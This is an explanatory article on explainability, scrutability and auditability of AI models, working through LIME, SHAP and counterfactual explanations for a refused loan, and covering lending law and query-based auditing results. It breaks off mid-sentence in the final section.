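# Explainability and scrutability as goals for making AI models more auditable

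## What explainability, scrutability and auditability mean

Explainability and scrutability affect how well an outsider can check an AI model. A model is explainable to the degree that people can account for its behaviour in terms their audience understands. It is scrutable if people can examine what it contains or does and correct it where it is wrong. Developers and regulators want these properties for many purposes, such as repairing faults and winning users' trust. Another purpose is auditability, which means that a system can be independently assessed against a stated standard. The standard might be a law against discrimination in lending, or a developer's own promise about what its model will refuse to do.

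Modern models are hard to audit because developers train them instead of writing out the rules that turn a loan application or a question into an output. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, until its outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. Large language models have billions of weights. When such a model processes an input, each internal layer computes another list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the output. An auditor who inspects the model sees these weights and activations, with no labels to show what they represent.

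An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal states. How much access an outsider gets depends on the developer and the law. Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* explains that a model can be a "black box" either because observers cannot see its internals or because they can see them but find them too complex to understand. White-box access removes the first obstacle, but an auditor may still face the second.

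### Terms that overlap

Mittelstadt also warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of interpretability, transparency or explainability. Differences between definitions matter to anyone applying a standard that uses one of these words.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model works, from its structure or its internal states. Mittelstadt considers a model fully interpretable when a human can understand the full set of causes of a given output. Other researchers call a model interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict what it will do. This definition is easier to test. In *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, a lecture on explanations for ordinary users, Tintarev (2023) describes one such test by Tim Draws and colleagues. People saw search results on disputed topics and had to guess whether a classifier had labelled each one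 as for, against or neutral. The classifier was right and wrong equally often, so people could not guess its labels just by reading the text well. How well they guessed depended on the combination of classifier and explanation method.

*Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) treats explainability and interpretability as synonyms. One reason to distinguish them is that someone who sends a spam filter a few hundred test messages may be able to explain that it blocks mail with many links without knowing how it calculates which messages to block.

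"Transparency" has the widest range of meanings. Mittelstadt uses it for information about how people and institutions designed, tested and govern a system. For Beaudouin and colleagues, it includes access to raw information, whether or not anyone can understand it, and explainability turns that information into something humans can follow. Researchers who study recommender systems, which pick films or products for a user, often use "transparency" to mean an account of how the system works inside. A company could therefore satisfy one of these definitions by publishing a governance policy and another by releasing the raw contents of a database.

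Auditability is a separate property. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) hold that a system can be auditable "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". Most of the conditions they name are mundane, such as documentation, traceable data, and access to logs and model attributes. Some of these have to be in place early because, as Mittelstadt points out, nobody can compute an explanation of a decision afterwards if the right data wasn't recorded while the system was running. Verma and colleagues still say that explainability contributes to an effective audit, and they list the opacity of complex models as a technical barrier.

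How much an explanation adds to an audit depends on the standard being checked. If a tumour detector must miss no more than two tumours in a hundred, an auditor can run it on a good set of test images and count the misses. If a lender must not use ethnicity, even indirectly through something like a postcode, the auditor can start by counting approvals but will also want to know what the decisions were based on. A rule about how a model must behave in untested situations is harder to check without some understanding of how the model works.

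### One decision or the whole model

An explanation of a model can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model as a whole. A loan applicant who learns that a lender's model rejected them because of a high debt-to-income ratio has a local explanation. A global explanation would describe how the model treats debt and every other factor across all applicants.

Global explanations are hard to obtain. According to Mittelstadt, a person can hold a model's entire logic in mind only if the model is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions between them. With larger models, people may settle for understanding a part, such as one branch of a decision tree. Another method is to build and study a simpler model that approximates the complex one, either for all inputs or only for those close to a particular decision. A narrow approximation can be both simple and accurate,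 but it is valid only for the inputs it covers, and an auditor who applies it to other cases may draw wrong conclusions.

In Mittelstadt's usage, a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. It can be global, as when someone builds a simple imitation of the entire model. The opposite approach is to use a model simple enough for people to read directly. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "post hoc" and "local" as equivalents, which is less helpful here.

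Whether an audience needs a global or a local explanation depends partly on timing. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a review of explanation methods for safety-critical systems, associates global explanations with the period before deployment and local ones with the moment of a prediction or the time after it. On that view, a regulator deciding whether to approve a driverless car needs a global explanation, while an investigator asking why the car failed to brake needs a local one.

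### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually drove the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who receives it. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, give the example of a system that presents a film with the words "It is a funny comedy". The sentence may help a viewer decide, even if the system chose the film by collaborative filtering (from the opinions of other users). In that case, an auditor who took the sentence as evidence of how the system selects films would be mistaken.

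Businesses sometimes have reason to prefer plausible explanations to accurate ones. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, observes that an explanation meant to persuade may have to highlight the features that promote sales instead of describing the model accurately. Honest developers can also mislead people unintentionally. McDermid and colleagues caution that interpretations which look more rigorous and complete than they are will contribute to unjustified trust.

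Researchers can test faithfulness, at least in part. Chen and colleagues describe two measures for explanations that list the features behind a recommendation. To measure the "probability of necessity", the tester removes the listed features and checks whether the item drops off the user's list. To measure the "probability of sufficiency", the tester keeps only the listed features and checks whether the item stays. Each recommendation scores 1 or 0 on each measure, and the scores are averaged over all explained recommendations. If 80 of 100 items disappear when the listed features are removed, the probability of necessity is 0.8. Low scores on both measures suggest that the explanations have little to do with how the model produces its recommendations, even if they sound sensible. Both measures assume that a feature can be removed cleanly, which is simple for a film's genre but much harder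 for an essay's tone.

### Scrutability, from tutoring software to recommender systems

The term "scrutability" comes from research on software that adapts to its user. A tutoring program, for instance, may keep a model of what it has inferred about each learner's knowledge and use it to choose exercises. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (Pardos, Fan and Jiang, 2018) credits the computer scientist Judy Kay with introducing the concept. In her original sense, a system is scrutable if learners can directly examine what it has inferred about them and, to a degree, how it made those inferences.

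Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, gives the example of Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wonders why it offered her a story about a Flipper film. Jane should be able to look up the value her profile assigns to such films and a record of how it was set. Perhaps she rated several of them highly, or ordered some from an online service that passed the information on. Kay's strongest reason for scrutability is that users should be able to feel in control. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, a workshop paper on adaptive teaching systems, adds that a teaching program should justify what it does by naming "the real drivers" of its adaptation to the learner. This reason is closer to auditing, and today it would be called a demand for faithful explanations.

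Pardos and colleagues report that later work extended the definition to models that the user can both examine and modify. Tintarev and Masthoff emphasize modification. Their list of seven aims that an explanation can serve defines transparency as "Explain how the system works" and scrutability as "Allow users to tell the system it is wrong".

In their survey, Chen and colleagues use "scrutability" to mean whether explanations correspond exactly to the recommendations, that is, whether and how the list would change if the explanation were different. This is closer to faithfulness than to Kay's idea, and users need not be able to correct anything. Chen and colleagues say the property mainly serves model designers.

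Neural networks make even Kay's original sense hard to satisfy. A tutoring program that stores "has mastered fractions: 70%" can show the learner that line, so whether to do so is a policy decision. Pardos and colleagues built a course recommender for students at the University of California, Berkeley, around a neural network whose internal state contained no such lines, so they trained it to also output words from the descriptions of the student's courses. For one chemistry student's first autumn, the five most probable words were "radioactive", "equivalent", "emphasis", "science" and "kinetics". The extra output did not make the course predictions less accurate. Students can inspect these words, but the recommendations may not depend on what the words describe, even though both come from the same internal state.

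Letting users correct a system creates problems for an auditor. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feeling in control from having control, and cites evidence that placebo controls can make users more satisfied without any improvement. When users do have control, they can make the system's record of them less accurate. *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models* raises the possibility that learners will alter or remove unflattering parts of their model, even correct ones.

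Explainability and scrutability can exist separately. Suppose a shop recommends a toy train "because you bought a wooden railway set". The explanation is faithful, but the railway set was a present for a nephew. The customer understands the error, but the site has no button for correcting it. Tintarev's lecture lists "Transparent, not Scrutable" among the combinations designers may end up with. Many systems offer little of either. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) write in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* that most applications give no detailed reasons for their selections and often leave users very limited means to correct them.

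If a developer publishes every weight of a language model, anyone can inspect the numbers, and anyone with the right equipment can change them. But the file of weights contains no explanation of why the model answers a question as it does, and a person who finds a wrong answer has no idea which of the billions of numbers to change to correct it.

### Kroll's argument and a reply

If faithful explanations are so hard to obtain, perhaps auditors should rely on other evidence. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that it is a category error to call a system inscrutable, because people build systems for a purpose and decide that a particular tool is fit for it. An outsider can demand to see the reasons for that decision even if nobody can follow the tool's calculations.

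Kroll describes two ways to understand a system. The first, which he calls "intensional", is to examine its design: who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and how they know that the finished product meets the requirements. He draws on fields such as aviation, where developers of safety-critical software present an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system operates as intended. The second, "extensional", is to examine the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes. Journalists at ProPublica did this when they found that a risk score for arrestees wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

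Kroll illustrates the first route with a credit model that might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay their loans. The correlation could be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and people could manipulate a model that relied on them. He expects proper validation to reject such a model before it is used on customers. He trusts explanations of individual decisions much less. They may be "just-so" stories, and because a system can explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one, they may further mislead people who already tend to believe machines. A right to individual explanations also does not reveal unfairness between groups.

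He concedes that learned systems are generally difficult to understand mechanistically, and that an audit can never guarantee to uncover a system's full mechanism. But he treats the resulting opacity as a choice by whoever applied a learning method without asking what it should capture, and he calls using inadequate technology in this way "malpractice".

One reply to Kroll, drawn from work on other subjects, is that learned behaviour may escape both routes. On design records, Beaudouin and colleagues explain that conventional verification compares software with a precise and comprehensive description of its intended behaviour. Engineers regard writing such a description for a neural network as the hardest problem in certifying one, and they also struggle to show that the network has no unintended functions. McDermid and colleagues add that developers of critical software refine their safety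 requirements in stages and verify each stage, whereas developers of learned models train and retrain until performance is satisfactory, and the standards of 2021 gave no basis for assuring the result. A developer could therefore keep excellent records that contain nothing about a behaviour the model learned from its data.

Testing inputs and outputs has a different weakness, because testers can check only the cases they think of, while learned models are meant to handle cases that were not in their training data. When a model produces a strange output, the people who built it may be unable to explain it. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* makes the strong claim that developers know in general how the statistical process works, but not how the system reaches a particular decision about a particular person. Some philosophers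 argue that such cases leave a "responsibility gap", an idea that *Find the Gap* traces to Matthias. On this view, the gap opens when learning systems act with little supervision and adapt to their surroundings.

Kroll's argument about blame is the more convincing one. A company that cannot predict its model's behavior has still chosen to release it, and McDermid and colleagues agree that people remain answerable for decisions made during development. But an auditor has to establish whether the model meets the standard, and knowing whom to hold responsible for a failure does not settle that. On a strict reading of Kroll's position, the auditor should not pass a model that its developer cannot verify. That would exclude most large language models from any serious use. An auditor unwilling to go that far has reason to look for further evidence in the model's weights and activations, and to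 ask how faithful any explanation drawn from them is.

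## A refused loan: explaining one decision after it is made

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and her bank's model estimates a 50% chance that she will default. The bank refuses every application whose estimated risk is above 22%, so it turns her down. The model combines hundreds of decision trees, and nobody at the bank can follow it from start to finish. But the bank can run it as often as it likes, on her application and on altered copies. From those runs alone, three common post-hoc methods (LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations) can each produce a local explanation.

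The two facts that matter in this example are that the applicant has a lot of debt and that she once made a payment late. The bank runs the model with each fact present or absent and keeps the rest of her application the same.

| Debt | Late payment | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0.10 | Accept |
| High | No | 0.20 | Accept |
| Low | Yes | 0.25 | Refuse |
| High | Yes | 0.50 | Refuse |

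High debt raises the estimate by 0.10 if there is no late payment and by 0.25 if there is one. High debt and a late payment together raise it by 0.40, which is 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects. So no single number is obviously "the effect of debt", and the methods deal with the extra 0.15 differently.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to approximate a complex model near a single case. It works like this:

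1. Describe the case in terms a person can understand, usually as a list of things that are present or absent.
2. Make altered copies of the case by removing some of those things at random.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear one with a limit on the number of features.

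LIME's explanation is a simple model g, chosen to minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here L is the error that g makes in imitating the original model f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. A more complicated g can imitate f better but is harder to read.

For the refused applicant, suppose the bank gives her real application a weight of 1, the copies with one fact removed a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both removed a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting linear model is then:

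estimated risk = 0.03 + 0.20 (if debt is high) + 0.25 (if there is a late payment)

The applicant learns that both facts counted against her, the late payment slightly more. But the formula gives her a risk of 0.48, while the model estimated 0.50. The error is larger for someone with neither problem (0.03 instead of 0.10). Some error is unavoidable because a linear formula cannot represent that the two facts together add more risk than the sum of their separate effects.

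The coefficients also depend on the weights. With equal weights they would be 0.175 and 0.225, and with nearly all the weight close to her application they would approach 0.25 and 0.30. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey of explanation methods, notes that "local" is hard to define and that small changes to a case can produce very different local explanations. With fifty features instead of two, the bank could not run every combination and would have to sample, which adds some random variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

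Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled copies and showing users the result. An auditor who receives LIME explanations from a bank should ask for that measurement too.

Explaining a single prediction can show an auditor a flaw that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain one of its predictions and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

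### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out that LIME and five other methods have the same form. Each gives every feature a number and adds the numbers to a starting value to approximate the model's output. Lundberg and Lee chose the numbers using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players when a player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In their method, SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), the players are the features and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and the starting value.

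To find one feature's share, start from the baseline and add the applicant's features one at a time. Note how much the output changes when the feature in question is added, and average that change over every possible order. As a formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all features, and S is any group of them that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The square bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

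With two features there are only two orders, so each change has a weight of 1/2:

- **Debt:** adding it first raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, and adding it second raises the risk from 0.25 to 0.50. The average of 0.10 and 0.25 is 0.175.
- **Late payment:** adding it first raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.25, and adding it second raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.50. The average of 0.15 and 0.30 is 0.225.

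The two values sum to 0.40, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.50. SHAP has split the extra 0.15 equally between the two facts.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this form with three properties. "Local accuracy" means that the baseline and the attributions add up to the model's actual output. "Missingness" means that a feature absent from the case gets zero. "Consistency" means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes more regardless of the other features, its attribution does not fall. LIME with its usual weights can violate local accuracy, as the 0.48 above shows. But Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's fitting procedure return the Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, uses those weights to estimate the values because calculating them exactly is impractical with many features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations.

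The applicant learns from the SHAP values that the late payment accounts for a little over half of her extra risk. An auditor with access to the model can recompute the values and confirm that they add up to the score. However, values computed with a different baseline would also add up to it.

### How the baseline changes the attribution

The values 0.175 and 0.225 explain how the applicant differs from someone with low debt and no late payment. The bank could have compared her with other people.

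| Compared with | Their risk | Due to debt | Due to late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, no late payment | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| High debt, no late payment | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Low debt, late payment | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| An even mix of the two accepted types | 0.15 | 0.0875 | 0.2625 |

Debt gets nothing in the second row because both people have it, and the late payment gets nothing in the third row for the same reason. All four rows are correct Shapley values for the same applicant and model. The last row is the average of the first two. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that attributions relative to a group are always the average of the attributions relative to each of its members.

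Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model trained on data from Lending Club, a US loan company. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for a refusal. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, recently opened accounts had an attribution of 0.10, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants only, recently opened accounts had 0.11 and the other three had 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Merrick and Taly prefer the second comparison, since a refused borrower wants to know what separates them from people who got a loan. They say the first would mislead people into thinking the other three features did not matter.

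There is often no neutral choice of baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) discusses baselines of all zeros, average values and randomly drawn values, and notes that an uninformative baseline may not exist. Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not settle the choice, because methods based on the Shapley value still differ in how they use the model and the training data, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains.

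The way a method fills in missing features can hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly imagine a hiring model for a removals company that recommends every man and no woman. Men make up 90% of the applicants, and every good lifter among them is a man. The average recommendation is 0.9, so when the model gives a man who lifts well a score of 1, the explanation must divide the difference of 0.10 between his sex and his lifting ability. SHAP as first defined fills in missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. It assigns 0.05 to each feature, although the model ignores lifting. Lifting gets credit because knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. Kernel SHAP draws the missing values from all applicants and correctly assigns 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting.

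An applicant also can't safely read an attribution as advice. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the score x₁ − x₂², for a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. If other people's x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average of x₂² is 13, and the person's x₂ has a Shapley value of −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The model is the same in both cases, and a higher x₂ would still lower the person's score.

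### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have led to a different output, rather than dividing up the score. An example is "with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have received the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such statements so they could understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again.

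The method searches for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real application x but gets the desired output y′. It minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model and d measures the distance between the two applications. The weight λ grows during the search until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. The division makes a change in income comparable with a change in the number of late payments. Simple addition tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features, which are easier to understand.

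Removing the refused applicant's late payment would lower her estimated risk to 0.20, below the cutoff of 0.22, and reverse the refusal. Removing her high debt would lower it only to 0.25, so the bank would still refuse her. Removing both would also reverse the refusal, but is a larger change than necessary.

She could not have learned this from LIME or SHAP, which showed that both facts contributed substantially to her score. Those methods explain the score without taking the cutoff into account. Her SHAP values would be the same if the cutoff were 0.30, where removing either fact would be enough for approval, or 0.15, where she would have to remove both. An applicant who saw only the attributions might reasonably pay off her debt, reapply and be refused again.

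The applicant cannot undo a late payment, but she can check whether it really happened. Wachter and colleagues consider helping people find such errors in their data an important use of counterfactuals. They also suggest offering several counterfactuals, since the person may be unable to make the smallest change. Their method treats features as independent, so it may produce unrealistic changes, such as a higher income with everything else the same.

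A counterfactual can sometimes give an auditor evidence of discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race. They then searched for the changes that would give five students an average predicted grade. For both black students, the nearest counterfactual included being white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. For the three white students, the counterfactuals changed only the exam score. Someone who saw only those three might have wrongly concluded that race played no part. Like Kroll, Wachter and colleagues would not rely on explanations of single decisions to find systematic bias. They prefer large-scale statistics, which is a problem for an auditor who has only the explanations.

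The textbook chapter *Explainability* observes that several partial explanations of one prediction can all be correct yet convey different information. So a law that requires "an explanation" must also specify which one the applicant gets.

### The reasons a US lender must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to explain refusals. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, says the notice must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. A lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

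*Comment for 1002.9* is the official interpretation of this rule by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that issues Regulation B. It requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as "age of automobile". The law therefore requires explanations to be faithful but allows them to be short. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The bank in the example could list "level of debt" and "late payment" without mentioning that only the late payment made the difference.

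The CFPB's interpretation also covers baselines, though not by that name. It describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a credit scoring system to select its reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. The Lending Club case suggests that the two comparisons may produce different reasons for the same refusal. Both are easiest to apply to a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor. In the example above, the effect of high debt depends on whether there is also a late payment, so the bank would need a method like SHAP to produce a figure for each factor, and would have to choose a baseline.

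For a few years the CFPB also had specific guidance on AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, the agency said that a lender could not excuse itself by arguing that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if the real reason was not on the list. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, but this did not repeal the regulation, and the official interpretation still requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons.

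Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to state reasons. The most significant for auditors is the end of the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its results for a protected group. Two community organisations sued over the changes in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

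Colorado has gone further than the federal rule. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and give people a way to correct mistakes. The last requirement provides scrutability as well as explanation. If the late payment in the example is an error, the applicant could find it and have it corrected.

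### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling and Article 86

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this meant. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

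The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her meaningful information, but the city authority in Vienna declined to enforce that court's ruling, and a second court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

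The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

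Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its methods were trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An independent body can therefore examine evidence that the customer may never see. The Court also ruled that national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

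Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the organisation used the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The decision need not be fully automated, so a bank would still have this duty if an employee approved the model's refusals. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

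The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86 and for most of the requirements on high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 appears to keep its original date, because the postponement concerns Chapter III of the Act and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is also in Chapter III, so until December 2027 a lender could argue that there are not yet any high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

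### Who holds the evidence

These laws place the duty on different organisations. In the Austrian case, the company that produced the score had to explain it. Under Article 86 and Regulation B, the duty falls on the organisation that made the decision, which may have bought the score from another company. A US lender that bought a score cannot just pass on what the supplier provides, because the CFPB says disclosing the use of a credit report, or the key factors behind a credit score, does not count as giving specific reasons. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS notes in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant then knows where to look for an error, but not how the model used the information.

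In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot argues that the organisation which must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. An AI-assisted decision may involve a chain of models, data sources and business rules controlled by several companies. Their logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or the thresholds applied. Suppliers also update and replace their models, so a system that a lender tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

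Repeating the calculations for the refused applicant would require the version of the model that scored her, her data as it stood then, the baseline and the cutoff of 0.22. If the bank bought the score from a supplier, it may have kept only the score itself, 0.50. Supervisors' rules for banks cover some of this, but the bank may also need a contract that entitles it to the supplier's records.

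## Auditing a lender from its decisions and explanations alone

Unlike the refused applicant, who wanted to understand one decision, an auditor has to check the bank's lending model as a whole. Suppose the bank keeps the model secret but will give the auditor the model's decision on any application, along with an explanation. This is black-box access with explanations added. How much the explanations help depends mainly on whether the auditor can believe them.

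### One query instead of hundreds

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, analyze this kind of audit by counting the queries it needs. The auditor sends invented applications to the lender one at a time. For each, the lender returns the model's decision and an explanation of a type that both sides agreed on beforehand. They assume that the auditor knows which family of models the lender's model belongs to and that the lender answers truthfully.

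The audit concerns one feature, such as postcode. Take two applications that are identical except for the postcode. If the model approves one and refuses the other, the pair is "responsive". Let s be the share of all such pairs that are responsive. Yadav and colleagues define an (ε, δ)-auditor as a procedure with two guarantees:

- If s is greater than ε, it answers "yes, the model is sensitive to this feature" with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
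- If s is zero, it always answers "no".

There is no guarantee when s lies between zero and ε, because a limited number of queries could easily miss an effect that rare.

The simplest procedure is to test random pairs until the auditor finds a responsive one. It needs no explanations, works for any model, and takes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/δ) pairs. To detect with 95% confidence a feature that matters in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 299 pairs, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

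Counterfactual explanations can reduce this to one query if the model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and approves anyone whose total reaches a cutoff. *XAudit* uses the counterfactual nearest to the application in straight-line distance. The shortest path to the flat boundary between refusal and approval is perpendicular to it, and moving along that path changes each feature in proportion to its weight. In symbols, x − x′ = c·w, where x is the application, x′ the counterfactual, w the list of weights and c a nonzero number. A feature that the model ignores has a weight of zero, so it stays the same.

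Suppose an applicant has an income of 3, a debt of 4 and a postcode score of 1, all on comparable scales. The lender refuses the application, and the auditor wants to know whether the model uses postcode.

| Hidden rule | Applicant's total | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if 2 × income − debt is at least 7 | 2 | Income 5, debt 3, postcode 1 |
| Approve if 2 × income − debt + 2 × postcode is at least 13 | 4 | Income 5, debt 3, postcode 3 |

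Both rules refuse the applicant, so the decision alone does not distinguish them. The counterfactual does, because it changes the postcode only under the second rule. Without explanations, the auditor could try to reconstruct the whole model, but that takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries for a linear classifier with d features.

The one-query result depends on how the lender measures distance. The method of Wachter and colleagues favours changes to only a few features. If income had the largest weight, the method might change income alone, even for a model that also used postcode. An unchanged postcode would therefore not show that the model ignored postcode.

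Other types of explanation help less. An "anchor" is a range of applications that all, or nearly all, get the same decision. Yadav and colleagues show that in the worst case anchors don't reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, though in an experiment on income data typical anchors more than halved it. For a decision tree, the lender can disclose the path that led to each decision. With these paths, an auditor needed an average of 54 queries to find that a 1,030-node tree trained on credit-default data used the borrower's sex, compared with 905 for random testing.

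All these savings require a truthful lender. Yadav and colleagues concede that the auditor cannot detect a lender that answers every query with a model other than the one it really uses. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, checking the explanations can take more queries than they save. By the standard bound the paper uses, verifying an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. The auditor would do better to ignore the anchors and test 299 random pairs.

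### How much data it takes to check the explanations

Many outsiders cannot choose their queries. A consumer group, for instance, might collect decisions and explanations from past loan applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many cases such a group would need to check whether the explanations match the decisions.

An explanation for applicant x can be treated as a pair (R, g), where R is a region of similar applications and g is a simple rule that is supposed to give the same decisions as the model f within that region. Anchors fit this description, and LIME roughly does, but SHAP does not. The error of an explanation is the share of applicants in R for whom g and f disagree. The auditor sets a threshold γ at which the error becomes unacceptable and tries to estimate what share of applicants received explanations with an error of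 at least γ.

An auditor can test an explanation only by looking at other applicants who fall within its region. The test therefore depends on the "locality" λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. If λ is one in a thousand, a sample of 100,000 people will include about a hundred in even the smallest region. If λ is one in a billion, the smallest region will almost certainly contain nobody in the sample but the applicant, so the auditor cannot tell an accurate rule from an invented one.

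An auditor might hope to combine many weak checks into one good estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this does not always work. Let ε be the larger of the auditor's two tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share. For any auditing method and any λ, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will fall outside the tolerances at least a third of the time if the number of cases n satisfies

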